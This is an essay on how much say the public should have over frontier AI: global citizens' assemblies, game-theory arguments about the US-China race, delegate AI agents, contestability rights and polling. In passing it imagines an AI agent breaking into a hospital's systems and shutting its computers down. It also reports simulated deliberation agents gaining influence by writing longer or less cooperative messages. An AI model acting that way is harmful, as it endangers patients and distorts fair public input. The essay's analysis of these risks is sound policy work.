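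Davies (2026) records in *Citizens’ Track on AI Governance* that supporters met at the UN's Geneva headquarters the day after the Dialogue ended to plan a track that would feed into both the UN process and the 2027 Geneva summit. Money was the main problem, and at the end of July the project had no dedicated budget, according to Connected by Data's *tim weeknotes* (2026), a staff member's working diary. The plan was to create a small "delivery unit" and to have hundreds of community assemblies report to the next Dialogue. In September the organisers held workshops online, in San Francisco and in Washington to design a toolkit for these assemblies. The Citizens' Track on AI website lists about 30 supporters, mostly non-profits and university groups.

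Hundreds of assemblies would produce more material than ministers could read, so someone would have to summarize it. If 300 groups each sent ten recommendations, an editor would have to reduce 3,000 recommendations to a few pages, and would have considerable power over what the world's citizens appeared to want. Canada's industry department had the same problem with its 64,600 answers. A common toolkit would help by giving every group similar questions, but whoever wrote it would set the agenda. Connected by Data is also working on a shared, multilingual format for recording what each assembly did and concluded, which would at least let outsiders check the summary against the originals.

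The Citizens' Track is one of several possible designs. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) listed five, including local dialogues that follow a common framework, large-scale online discussion platforms, and a body that would pay existing assemblies to take up AI. The last is probably the cheapest, because a standing climate assembly, for instance, already has members, facilitators and a relationship with officials, and could spend a weekend on data centres' energy use.

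### The AI race as a stag hunt

Landemore and Tang propose a more ambitious purpose for an assembly. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a global assembly could help companies and governments slow down together. The two had already called for ordinary people to have a role in governing AI in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023), written with Andrew Sorota.

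The proposals for a global assembly begin with an unusual agreement among rivals. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI models to improve more slowly and promised outside evaluators the kind of access to the company's systems that an employee has. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours and made the same promise. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had also urged Washington to support an international slowdown.

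Landemore and Tang think agreement among chief executives isn't enough, because American companies are racing each other while the United States races China. The companies and American officials defend the domestic race by arguing that China will win if America slows down, so ending the international race would remove the main excuse for the domestic one.

Landemore and Tang think the two governments are playing a stag hunt, a game named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, which is a certain but much smaller meal, and the stag then escapes. Every hunter would rather have a share of the stag, and goes after a hare only for fear that someone else is about to. Many people instead assume that the governments are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing,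 whatever the other does.

Some invented numbers show why the difference matters. Suppose that this is how much a government values each outcome, with higher numbers being better:

| | The rival slows down | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The government slows down | 4 | 0 |
| The government races | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the government's estimate of the probability that its rival will slow down. Slowing down is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Slowing down is better when *p* is more than two-thirds. A government that puts the probability at 60% will race, even though it would prefer that both slowed down. If better information raised its estimate to 70%, it would slow down without being forced to.

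Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, because the government believes that a lead in AI would let it dominate the world. Racing is then worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* for every possible value of *p*. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the government will race even if it is certain that its rival will slow down.

If Landemore and Tang are right that the game is a stag hunt, the two sides need assurance rather than a world government. They argue that assurance requires verification, so that each side can see what the other is doing, and a witness that all sides believe. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could do some of the verifying. But the companies engage these evaluators, who judge the results against risk thresholds the companies wrote. That would do little to reassure a rival company, and even less to reassure the Chinese government.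 So Landemore and Tang want the witness to be a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of both the companies and national governments.

### Would governments change course?

Most of this argument is sensible, and the criticism of the evaluators is particularly good. The weakest step is the last, that an assembly people find credible would lead a government to behave differently.

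A global assembly would be poorly suited to verifying compliance. Finding out whether a laboratory is secretly training a larger model requires inspecting its computers and records. A few hundred people chosen by lottery could not do that, so they would rely on technical inspectors. If the Chinese government distrusted the inspectors, it would have little reason to trust an assembly that believed them. The assembly could do more to help set risk thresholds. Companies now decide for themselves how much danger is too much, and a global assembly would have a better claim to make that decision than any company's board. But setting thresholds is closer to legislating than to verification, and it would not help governments find out whether others were cheating.

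The assembly's membership might also be a problem. If 100 places went to countries in proportion to population, India would have about 18, China 17 and the United States four. That would be fair to the world's people, but an American president would be unlikely to let such a body decide how fast American companies develop AI. American officials would also ask whether the Chinese members felt free to disagree with their government. The organisers could give the two AI powers the same number of seats, but that might make the assembly less representative of everyone else, even if it became more acceptable to those two countries.

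Governments can ignore even a credible body. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that in five national polls in 2026, between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The Trump administration still rejected calls for a slowdown. A recommendation from a global assembly, most of whose members cannot vote in American elections, is unlikely by itself to have more effect than American public opinion did.

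Landemore and Tang could reply that this is a stag hunt, in which Trump refuses to slow down for fear that China won't, and assurance would remove his reason. Some of what he told reporters fits this, but he also said that "whoever wins AI, wins". That remark treats winning alone as the prize, as in the second version of the numbers, where assurance makes no difference. Landemore and Tang have a strong case that a shared slowdown would be better for both countries. But governments act on what they believe the prize is, and an assembly would have to change that belief before its assurances could matter.

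Landemore's August essay gives a fuller account of how an assembly might gain influence. She proposes three stages. First, AI chatbots would ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and draft a statement within months. People would then discuss and correct the draft online, with AI systems as facilitators. Finally, national and local assemblies, with referendums where possible, would lead to a global assembly that could approve, amend or replace the text. Like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the final text would not be legally binding, but governments and campaigners could cite it against those who violate it.

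That comparison is modest and probably right, but the declaration took decades to become influential, and Landemore doubts there is time even for a proper assembly process before AI becomes much more powerful. She also suggests that countries that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research or chip supplies. This might worry a small country, but it is hard to see who could cut off the United States, whose companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips.

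The two essays also differ on the role of the laboratories. The September essay calls for an assembly independent of them, but the August essay relies on them for the first stage, because only they can reach so many people quickly. Landemore treats this as an interim measure and wants the UN to make sure that the companies don't end up owning the process. But OpenAI, Google and Meta don't offer their chatbots in China, so the first draft would contain few opinions from there, although China's government is one of the two that most need reassurance.

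National citizens' assemblies have changed policy when an official procedure connected them to a decision. In Ireland, an assembly recommended in 2017 that the country liberalise its abortion law, a parliamentary committee took up the proposal, and voters approved the constitutional change in a referendum the next year. In France, President Macron promised to pass on a climate convention's proposals "without filter", but the government and parliament then weakened or dropped many of them. A global assembly would have to persuade governments by reputation alone, because it would have no parliament to debate its advice and no referendum to settle the matter. The closest equivalent to a world parliament is the UN General Assembly, and the United States did not attend the UN's Dialogue on AI.

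There are also ways to provide assurance without an assembly. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a pact with agreed warning signs and enforceable brakes. Wagman also thinks that restraint makes sense only if each side is confident that the other is constrained too, but wants that confidence to come from the terms of the pact. Getting both governments to agree to the brakes would be difficult, but they would not also have to accept the authority of a new body. An assembly could still contribute to such a pact by advising on which warning signs should count. That is closer to the tasks that *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* recommends, such as setting limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency.

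### AI agents that deliberate for people

Software might do some of the deliberating if assemblies are too slow and expensive. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, tested AI agents that represent individual people. Each agent interviews a person about a policy question and then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other people's agents. Another model drafts a policy and revises it after each round.

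The researchers began with simulated participants. They had language models invent personal histories for imaginary Americans, and ran 1,000 discussions about how to govern large groups of AI agents. The discussions produced some interesting ideas, such as protection for an AI agent that reports another's misconduct. But every discussion ended at the earliest possible point because the simulated participants already agreed. Real people rarely agree so quickly, so a government that relied on such a simulation could easily conclude, wrongly, that the public was united.

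To create conflict, the team then asked the agents to divide a budget among four priorities. They measured a participant's influence by how close the final budget came to the one that person had wanted. If someone wanted to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group chose 25 for each, the differences would add up to 40. Subtracting half of that from 100 gives a similarity of 80 out of 100.

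In nearly 6,000 of these simulated discussions, agents had more influence if they were instructed to write longer messages or to cooperate less. They also had more influence if they spoke later or asked for specific numbers. Agents that ran on Anthropic's Claude had more influence than the others, and those that ran on a model from Mistral had less. In a public process, people who knew these tactics or could pay for a better model would get more of what they wanted. Facilitators on a citizens' panel are there partly to prevent such unequal influence.

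In the last experiment, 746 American adults each tried three methods, on different topics, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 10. Taking part in the discussion personally scored 7.6, having an agent do it scored 6.9, and being interviewed by a single AI model that then wrote the policy scored 6.1. On these ratings, the agents closed just over half of the gap between the single model and taking part personally. On another measure of satisfaction, they closed 68% of it. People considered the agents about as fair as taking part themselves, but 80% were at least moderately worried about manipulation.

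Nobody in the study talked to another human. In the "direct" discussion, one person argued with four AI agents playing the parts of other people, and some participants found it hard to keep up. When the researchers asked how agents compared with a discussion among humans, which nobody had tried, opinion was evenly divided. The study therefore shows that people prefer an agent to a single model that decides everything, but it cannot show how an agent compares with a citizens' panel.

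The main objection to simulation is that the public does not take part. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's essay series *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels criticise simulations that replace citizens with an algorithm's version of their views. This criticism applies fully to the imaginary Americans, who had no preferences of their own to represent. A model's guesses about the public may also be wrong in a consistent direction. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 leading models with surveys from 88 countries. It found that the models often held more extreme values than the average person, and in some cases were more secular or individualist than any society surveyed.

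The objection is weaker when an agent has interviewed a real person. The people in the study mostly thought their agents had represented them accurately, and they changed their own budgets by almost as much after using an agent (13.9 percentage points) as after taking part themselves (15.4). But some felt they had lost control, and one wrote that "my agent was steamrolled". A person taking part can hear a new argument, reconsider and say so, whereas an agent goes on defending what its owner thought at the interview. Anthis and colleagues recognise this and recommend using agents to extend human participation, not to replace it.

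They also suggest that agents could discuss confidential information that a government or company can't share with the public. This would be very useful for frontier AI, since a citizens' panel can't read the results of a test of whether a model helps people make nerve gas. But the people the agents represented couldn't read the discussion either, so they would have to trust whoever ran the agents, which might be the company whose model was being discussed.

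## The arguments over how much the public should decide

Few people in the debate over frontier AI argue that the public should have no say in it. Even the developers call for democratic control. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), its proposal for an American law, OpenAI wrote that "democratic governments—not private companies acting alone" must ultimately determine the rules. The dispute is about what democratic control requires. Some think that elected governments should decide with advice from experts, and that voters can remove them if they decide badly. Others want ordinary citizens to take part between elections. Some critics think that people need a right to challenge decisions more than invitations to discuss them.

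### The case for experts and ministers

One reason to leave decisions to a few people is speed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to greet another tree. He wrote that in four years AI models had gone from struggling with a single line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. If parliaments are too slow for this, a citizens' assembly that must first recruit its members and teach them the subject seems even less able to keep up.

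The argument is right about emergencies. If an AI agent has broken into a hospital's computers, somebody has to act within hours. But many of the disputed decisions aren't that urgent. AISI has had to choose which harms to study since 2023, and an assembly could have advised on that choice several times. Amodei still wants the government to block dangerous AI rather than leave companies alone, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

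Technical difficulty and secrecy are better reasons to limit the public's role, at least in testing. Working out why a model behaved dangerously takes specialised training, and a detailed test report on nerve agents could teach a reader how to make them. Sixty people picked by lottery shouldn't receive such a report, but they don't need it to discuss how much danger is tolerable. Most MPs couldn't follow it either, and nobody concludes that Parliament should have no say about nerve agents. Secrecy also makes it harder to rely on ministers, because voters who can't see the evidence can't tell whether ministers used it well.

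In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich favours making the ordinary work of existing democratic institutions more democratic. The Odyssean Institute, which promotes its own method of citizens' deliberation, quotes his view that democratising AI through more participation is "resource intensive" and "morally myopic". His position has considerable merit. A parent with two jobs shouldn't have to spend three weekends on an AI panel to get a safe chatbot, just as she doesn't have to inspect restaurant kitchens to get a safe meal.

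The link between votes and decisions on AI is weak. British voters elected a party that promised binding rules for frontier developers, but those rules are not yet in place. American voters may not have a party to choose. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported that 39% of American adults trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, while 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. The 39% have no obvious way to change AI policy by voting.

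Himmelreich's remedy would still fix much of what has gone wrong. An act that gave AISI duties and made it report to Parliament would improve the ordinary work of government without a citizens' panel. A minister who cites his argument to refuse a panel, but also refuses the act, ignores his case for improving ordinary government.

OpenAI's proposal has a similar gap. It wants Congress to make CAISI permanent, require the most capable models to undergo its tests before release, and make companies publish the findings and their response. This would be a real advance on voluntary testing. But CAISI could not "approve or block deployments", and if it did not finish testing in time, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI expects "policymakers, industry, and technical experts" to settle the details. It also wants federal law to override state laws on the same risks, although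 elected legislatures in California, New York and Illinois have already acted on them.

OpenAI argues that a new institution should build expertise before it takes on more responsibility. That is sensible for the first few years, but the proposal sets no date or condition for handing the release decision to the government. Congress would write the procedure, but a company would still decide whether to release a dangerous model to the public.

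### How much risk is too much

Supporters of wider participation point out that deciding how much risk to accept is a value judgement. In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026) wants the public to define "the values and the priorities" while experts handle the technical implementation.

Suppose that four out of 100 new models would seriously help someone build a weapon. A strict test would stop all four but also hold back 30 harmless models. A lenient test would stop three of the four and hold back five harmless ones. Engineers can estimate these numbers, but they can't determine by experiment whether stopping the fourth dangerous model is worth delaying 25 more harmless ones, some of which might have helped doctors diagnose cancer.

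There is some evidence against the common worry that the public would simply demand zero risk. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) describes a survey of 24,493 people in 11 countries. Demand for strict rules on AI at work was highest in scenarios where job losses brought firms no extra profit, and fell sharply where AI also created new jobs. The scenario changed people's answers on both the left and the right. The questions were about jobs, though, and people may find it much harder to weigh a very unlikely catastrophe.

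Defenders of ministerial decisions have a better reply: governments make value judgements for voters all the time. A minister who raises a speed limit accepts some extra deaths in return for shorter journeys. So the example of the two tests shows that engineers have no special authority to choose between them, but not that citizens should make the choice directly.

The judgements involved are also becoming more consequential. In its statement of 30 November 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Specialists should measure that gap in capability, but how wide it should be allowed to get depends on how people want to live, and computer scientists' opinions on that should count for no more than anyone else's.

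### From being affected to having a say

The usual argument for giving the public a direct say is that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, which democratic theorists call the all-affected principle. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) applies this principle to the documents that set out how a model should behave. Frazier argues that the public "will live with the consequences" of the values developers choose, so it "ought to have some role" in choosing them.

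The principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it would extend the vote too far. Robert Nozick gave a counterexample in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If four men propose to the same woman, her answer will affect all of them deeply, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on whom she marries. Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that nobody can list the affected people before knowing what the options are and what will be decided. He concluded that a consistent version of the principle would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything.

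A strict AI safety rule affects OpenAI's investors at least as directly as it affects a nurse in Leeds. If being affected were enough to give someone a say, the companies would have a strong claim to help write their own rules.

So the principle needs a restriction. The woman in Nozick's example may ignore her suitors because the decision is about her own life. A developer that releases a dangerous model puts other people's lives at risk, and those people can't avoid the risk by not using the product. Unlike an investor, who chose the risk and can sell the shares, someone in Nairobi who might die in a pandemic that a model helped to start didn't choose the risk, can't get out of it, and has no vote in the country that regulates the developer.

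That seems enough to entitle the person in Nairobi to something, but not necessarily to a vote. Strict rules that protected her, with compensation if they failed, might serve her better than one vote among eight billion. Being affected entitles her to decide only if there is some further reason, such as that nobody else will reliably protect her. That reason is quite plausible for people outside the United States and China, and it is the best argument for something like the proposed global assembly.

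Frazier concludes only that the public should have "some role", which could mean almost anything, but his proposal goes much further. A council of 100 randomly selected Americans would serve for two years, after three months of briefing. They would choose three model constitutions from a pool submitted by developers, research groups and members of the public who had collected 100,000 signatures. Any company that wanted federal contracts for its models would have to train them on one of the three. Companies could refuse, but Frazier expects that few would, and that other customers would come to prefer models that meet the same standard. The council would therefore shape models used by people abroad, who could not be selected for it.

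People who live with a technology may also know things about it that experts miss, as the residents of Denver did about their storekeepers. This is a strong reason to listen to them, but it doesn't entitle them to make the decision. The argument is also much stronger for chatbots and benefit systems than for catastrophes, because nobody has yet lived through an epidemic started with a model's help.

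### Industry money

Participation can also counterbalance industry. *Give the American people a say in how AI develops* (Gioino, 2026) describes the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the state's frontier safety law. Leading the Future, a campaign group funded partly by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent more than $7.6 million against Bores because of that law. Another group, which received $20 million from Anthropic, spent money supporting him. Outside spending in the race passed $40 million, and Bores lost.

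OpenAI's November statement about keeping people in control also lists Brockman as an author. He may see no contradiction, since someone can support limits on superintelligence and still dislike a particular state law. But a voter who hears that elections already give the public control over AI might reasonably ask how much of the campaign AI companies' executives and investors paid for.

This weakens the idea that an election provides a clear mandate. It is not simple evidence that money buys AI policy, because the industry funded both sides and Bores might have lost anyway. In a survey from February and March 2026 that Gioino cites, 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. There is still no general federal AI law.

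Members of a citizens' panel have no campaigns to finance, which is an advantage over politicians. But companies can still influence a panel by paying for it, supplying the witnesses or choosing the question. Limits on campaign spending would address Bores's problem more directly than a panel would. Companies also know things about their models that nobody else knows, so excluding them entirely would lead to worse decisions.

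### Participation as cover

Some advocates of more democracy are among those who most distrust participation exercises. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that companies usually decide which questions the public may discuss and whether to act on the answers. Industry interviews they cite suggest that commercial laboratories prefer quick consultations on narrow subjects to involving the public in deciding what problem a product should solve. A company can then claim to have heard all sides while carrying on as before.

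The Odyssean Institute thinks OpenAI's 2023 funding programme looks like "market research masquerading as a public good". It also criticises Anthropic's exercise with the Collective Intelligence Project, because some of the resulting principles were as vague as "AI should be more convenient". In its view, the organisers hadn't told participants enough about what language models can do. The Institute was planning a rival process, but the complaint is fair, because people who get ten minutes and no briefing will mostly produce slogans.

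Governments have their own reasons to favour consultation, including the prospect of greater public trust. *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust* (Margetts and Mökander, 2025) summarises a Tony Blair Institute paper, which warns that a lack of trust will undermine the British government's plans for growth unless it includes the public in AI development. Rose makes a similar case using Taiwan, where Audrey Tang says trust rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020 as her colleagues introduced new ways to consult people. Other events in those years, including Taiwan's unusually successful response to the early pandemic, may also have contributed to the rise.

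Building trust is a risky reason to consult the public, because a government that holds a panel to make people comfortable with AI won't be pleased if the panel asks for less AI. Laws and regulation may also be a more direct way to reassure people. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort*, published in March 2025, reports that 72% of 3,513 UK residents surveyed said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI.

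Despite the critics' objections, a weak exercise can still teach officials something, and boycotting it leaves only the companies taking part. But participation helps only if the organisers have left something undecided. Before accepting an invitation, a charity could ask which decision its comments might change and when it will get an answer. If the organisers can't say, the exercise probably isn't meant to inform a decision.

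### What a lottery cannot give

The philosopher Cristina Lafont accepts that citizens' assemblies can be useful but thinks they should not make binding decisions. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she argues that such decisions would require the rest of the population to defer blindly to people it did not choose and cannot hold to account.

Suppose Frazier's council votes 55 to 45 for a cautious constitution, under which chatbots refuse many medical questions. A woman in rural Ohio with no doctor nearby thinks this is a terrible mistake. The organisers tell her that the council mirrors the population, so people like her took part, but she doesn't know whether the members most like her voted for the constitution. The three months of briefing make this worse in one way, because the members now know far more than she does and no longer think as the public does. The briefing was meant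 to have this effect, but it means the members can't claim simply to be expressing the public's opinion.

Cohen and Suzor write that unless organisers take great care over who takes part, deliberating citizens will often "lack mandates and competence" to make assumptions about absent people's lives. This problem is especially hard for general-purpose models, whose uses and users keep changing.

Defenders of assemblies can answer that the woman in Ohio didn't choose CAISI's engineers either, and that she had the same chance as anyone else of being selected for the council. That equal chance is fair in one sense, but it gives her no way to contest the council's decisions after the lottery. If Congress had made the same choice, she could campaign against her representative. Under Frazier's plan, she could still press Congress to repeal the procurement rule, which makes his council easier to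 defend than one with final authority.

Lafont's objection hardly applies to an assembly that only advises. She suggests using assemblies to start debate among the wider public, for instance by showing that informed citizens disagree with current policy. None of the AI panels held so far had binding power, so the objection matters mainly for proposals to give future panels more power. It also presents supporters of those proposals with a dilemma, because giving an assembly power is hard to justify but one without it is easy to ignore.

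### The right to object

Cohen and Suzor care more about who can object to decisions than about who is invited to participate. They want *contestability*, meaning that groups outside a company can challenge its decisions and get a response. This requires that people can organise, that power is divided so nobody judges their own case, and that challengers have information that doesn't come from the company. Abiri adds practical details, including an impartial reviewer with access to the evidence, a published timetable, and remedies that can correct the rule as well as the individual result.

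For frontier AI, it might work like this. A developer decides that a new model is below its own risk threshold. An association of hospitals thinks the company has underestimated the danger of cyber attacks and asks for a review. An independent reviewer reads the full test results, including the parts that are unsafe to publish, and has to answer within 30 days. If the association is right, the reviewer can order better safeguards and make the company change how it sets the threshold.

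A right like this protects people whom a majority overlooks, because they can challenge a technology without majority support. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's March 2025 survey, 39% of the general population were concerned about facial recognition in policing, compared with 57% of Black people and 52% of Asian people. A vote might well approve the technology, and so might a representative panel with few Black members.

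However, objections tend to come after decisions. If a developer has already published a model's weights, a successful review can't undo the release, so for irreversible decisions the right to challenge them has to apply before release. Companies can object too, with more lawyers than the hospitals have, and a developer might use the same procedure to delay every restriction. AISI presents another problem because it tests models but doesn't approve them, which leaves people no approval decision to challenge.

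Cohen and Suzor write mainly about companies, and they want contestation alongside participation, not instead of it. That seems right, because even if an objector tells officials that a threshold is wrong, somebody still has to say what it should be.

### Four tasks

People on all sides could agree on a good deal if they stopped treating "AI governance" as a single job. In August 2026, *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* divided it into four jobs.

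| Task | Who should do it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Stating values and how much risk is acceptable | A citizens' assembly | The question is about collective purposes, and there is time to discuss it |
| Diagnosing a technical incident | Specialists | It needs speed and expertise, and the details may be dangerous to share |
| Choosing an emergency response | Officials, within limits that an assembly helped set beforehand | There is no time to deliberate, but officials still need public limits |
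| Reviewing whether institutions acted legitimately | A citizens' assembly | People can judge officials' conduct against agreed norms |

Suppose an assembly recommends, and Parliament agrees, that ministers may suspend an AI service for up to 72 hours in an emergency but may not read its users' conversations. A year later, an agent starts shutting down hospital computers. AISI's engineers trace it to one developer's model, and a minister suspends the service that evening. A new panel later finds that the suspension was justified, but that it lasted five days and nobody had asked Parliament for an extension.

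Most of the positions are fairly consistent with this arrangement. The specialists and the minister could act at once, and the public had a say in the limits on what they could do. Lafont's objection has little force here because Parliament adopted those limits. The arrangement also fits the view of the British MPs who want government, accountable to Parliament, to have the final say on acceptable risk.

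Values and diagnosis are harder to separate than the table suggests. Engineers who choose between a strict test and a lenient one are deciding how many dangerous models to let through, and they may not notice that this is a value judgement. An assembly that says only that "humans must stay in control" doesn't help them choose. To help, it would have to discuss a choice more like the hypothetical one between delaying 30 models and delaying five, with an expert to explain the figures.

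Reviewing officials' conduct is also harder than stating values, because the panel might need secret evidence to judge whether the minister overreacted. Security-cleared lawyers could read it for the panel, but the members would then have to trust the lawyers. And the division does not require a government to act on the public's views, so it could hold an excellent assembly on values and still leave the companies to set the thresholds.

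### What polls have found

Polls avoid some of these difficulties because they are quick and reach people who would never join a panel. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reports a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, the British research body where Parker works. YouGov collected the data for another British survey, which Diffusion.Au describes in full in *UK Compass* and summarises in *UK AI Compass*. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) and Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) report results for the United States.

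| Source | Respondents and date | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parker | 1,928 UK adults, late 2025 | Importance of independent regulation of AI | 89% important, 1% "not at all" important |
| Diffusion.Au | 2,911 UK adults, December 2025 | Real powers for AISI "or similar" to make AI systems safe | 78% in favour |
| Sacchi and Buzzelli | 24,493 people in 11 countries, 2024 to 2025 | An independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI | From about 60% in favour in Italy and South Korea to over 80% in the UK |
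| Sargent and colleagues | 2,000 US adults, March and April 2025 | Importance of safety monitoring and oversight for the most capable systems, out of 10 | 78% gave 6 or more, 48% gave 10 |
| Navigator Research | Americans, October 2026 | More or less regulation of AI | 66% more, 12% less |
| Labow | 2,140 US adults, 24 to 28 September 2026 | Pace of AI development in the US | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |

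The results are consistent across countries and pollsters, and they plainly don't show support for leaving AI alone, but the details depend on the wording. CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* reported the Ada Lovelace Institute's result as 89% support for an independent regulator "equipped with enforcement powers". In Parker's account, the 89% said that independent regulation was important. In a separate result, 89% wanted "government or regulators" to be able to halt the use of harmful tools. Many people presumably gave both answers, but some of them may want ministers to hold that power.

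In the same survey, 89% agreed that companies should hold back AI products until somebody has proved them safe, "even if this slows things down". The statement mentions delay but not what people might lose by waiting. It also requires proof of safety, which nobody can provide for a general-purpose model.

Support is somewhat more divided when pollsters ask who should be in charge. Sargent and colleagues asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI, and the most common single answer was "None of the above". They treat this answer as having no opinion, but it could equally mean that respondents thought all the options were bad. More than half of those who chose an option picked a multinational or public-private partnership. Navigator Research let people name three bodies they trusted to regulate AI, and 48% chose independent experts outside government and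 industry. A new federal agency got 33%, and AI companies and an international organisation got 21% each.

That looks like a good result for the expert side of the argument, though AISI and CAISI are both inside government. It offers little evidence about support for citizens' assemblies, which weren't among the options Navigator reported. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, found a more populist answer in a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, who thought the American public, rather than billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide AI's future. The poll was for Who Decides, a new organisation that Bores had founded, and few people will choose billionaires over a public that includes them.

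The same voters ranked AI last of 13 issues they cared about. But in Navigator's polls, the share of Americans who put AI among the five issues the president and Congress should focus on tripled from 7% in December 2025 to 21% in October 2026. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, a review of British and American surveys, found that many people hold mixed or inconsistent views, which is normal for a subject they have only recently started to think about.

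### What a poll can show about legitimacy

Legitimacy in the empirical sense depends on what people believe, which polls can measure. Polls are particularly good at showing when legitimacy is in doubt. Parker reports that 84% of British adults are concerned that the government will put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's, so ministers can't claim that silence means consent.

A poll can't show that an institution's power is rightful, because a majority may be content with an institution that treats a minority badly. The figures on facial recognition suggest how easily that could happen. Answering a poll also doesn't authorise anyone to act. The 1,928 people in the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey weren't voting, and most had probably never thought about how an AI regulator would work.

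Even as a measure of belief, these polls are limited because most of them ask about institutions that don't exist. It is easy to support an independent regulator before it has made a decision you dislike. If Britain had one, and it held back a popular model for three months, pollsters could ask the people who had been waiting for that model whether the regulator had the right to do it. If they said yes, that would be better evidence that the public accepts the regulator's authority than the 89% is.
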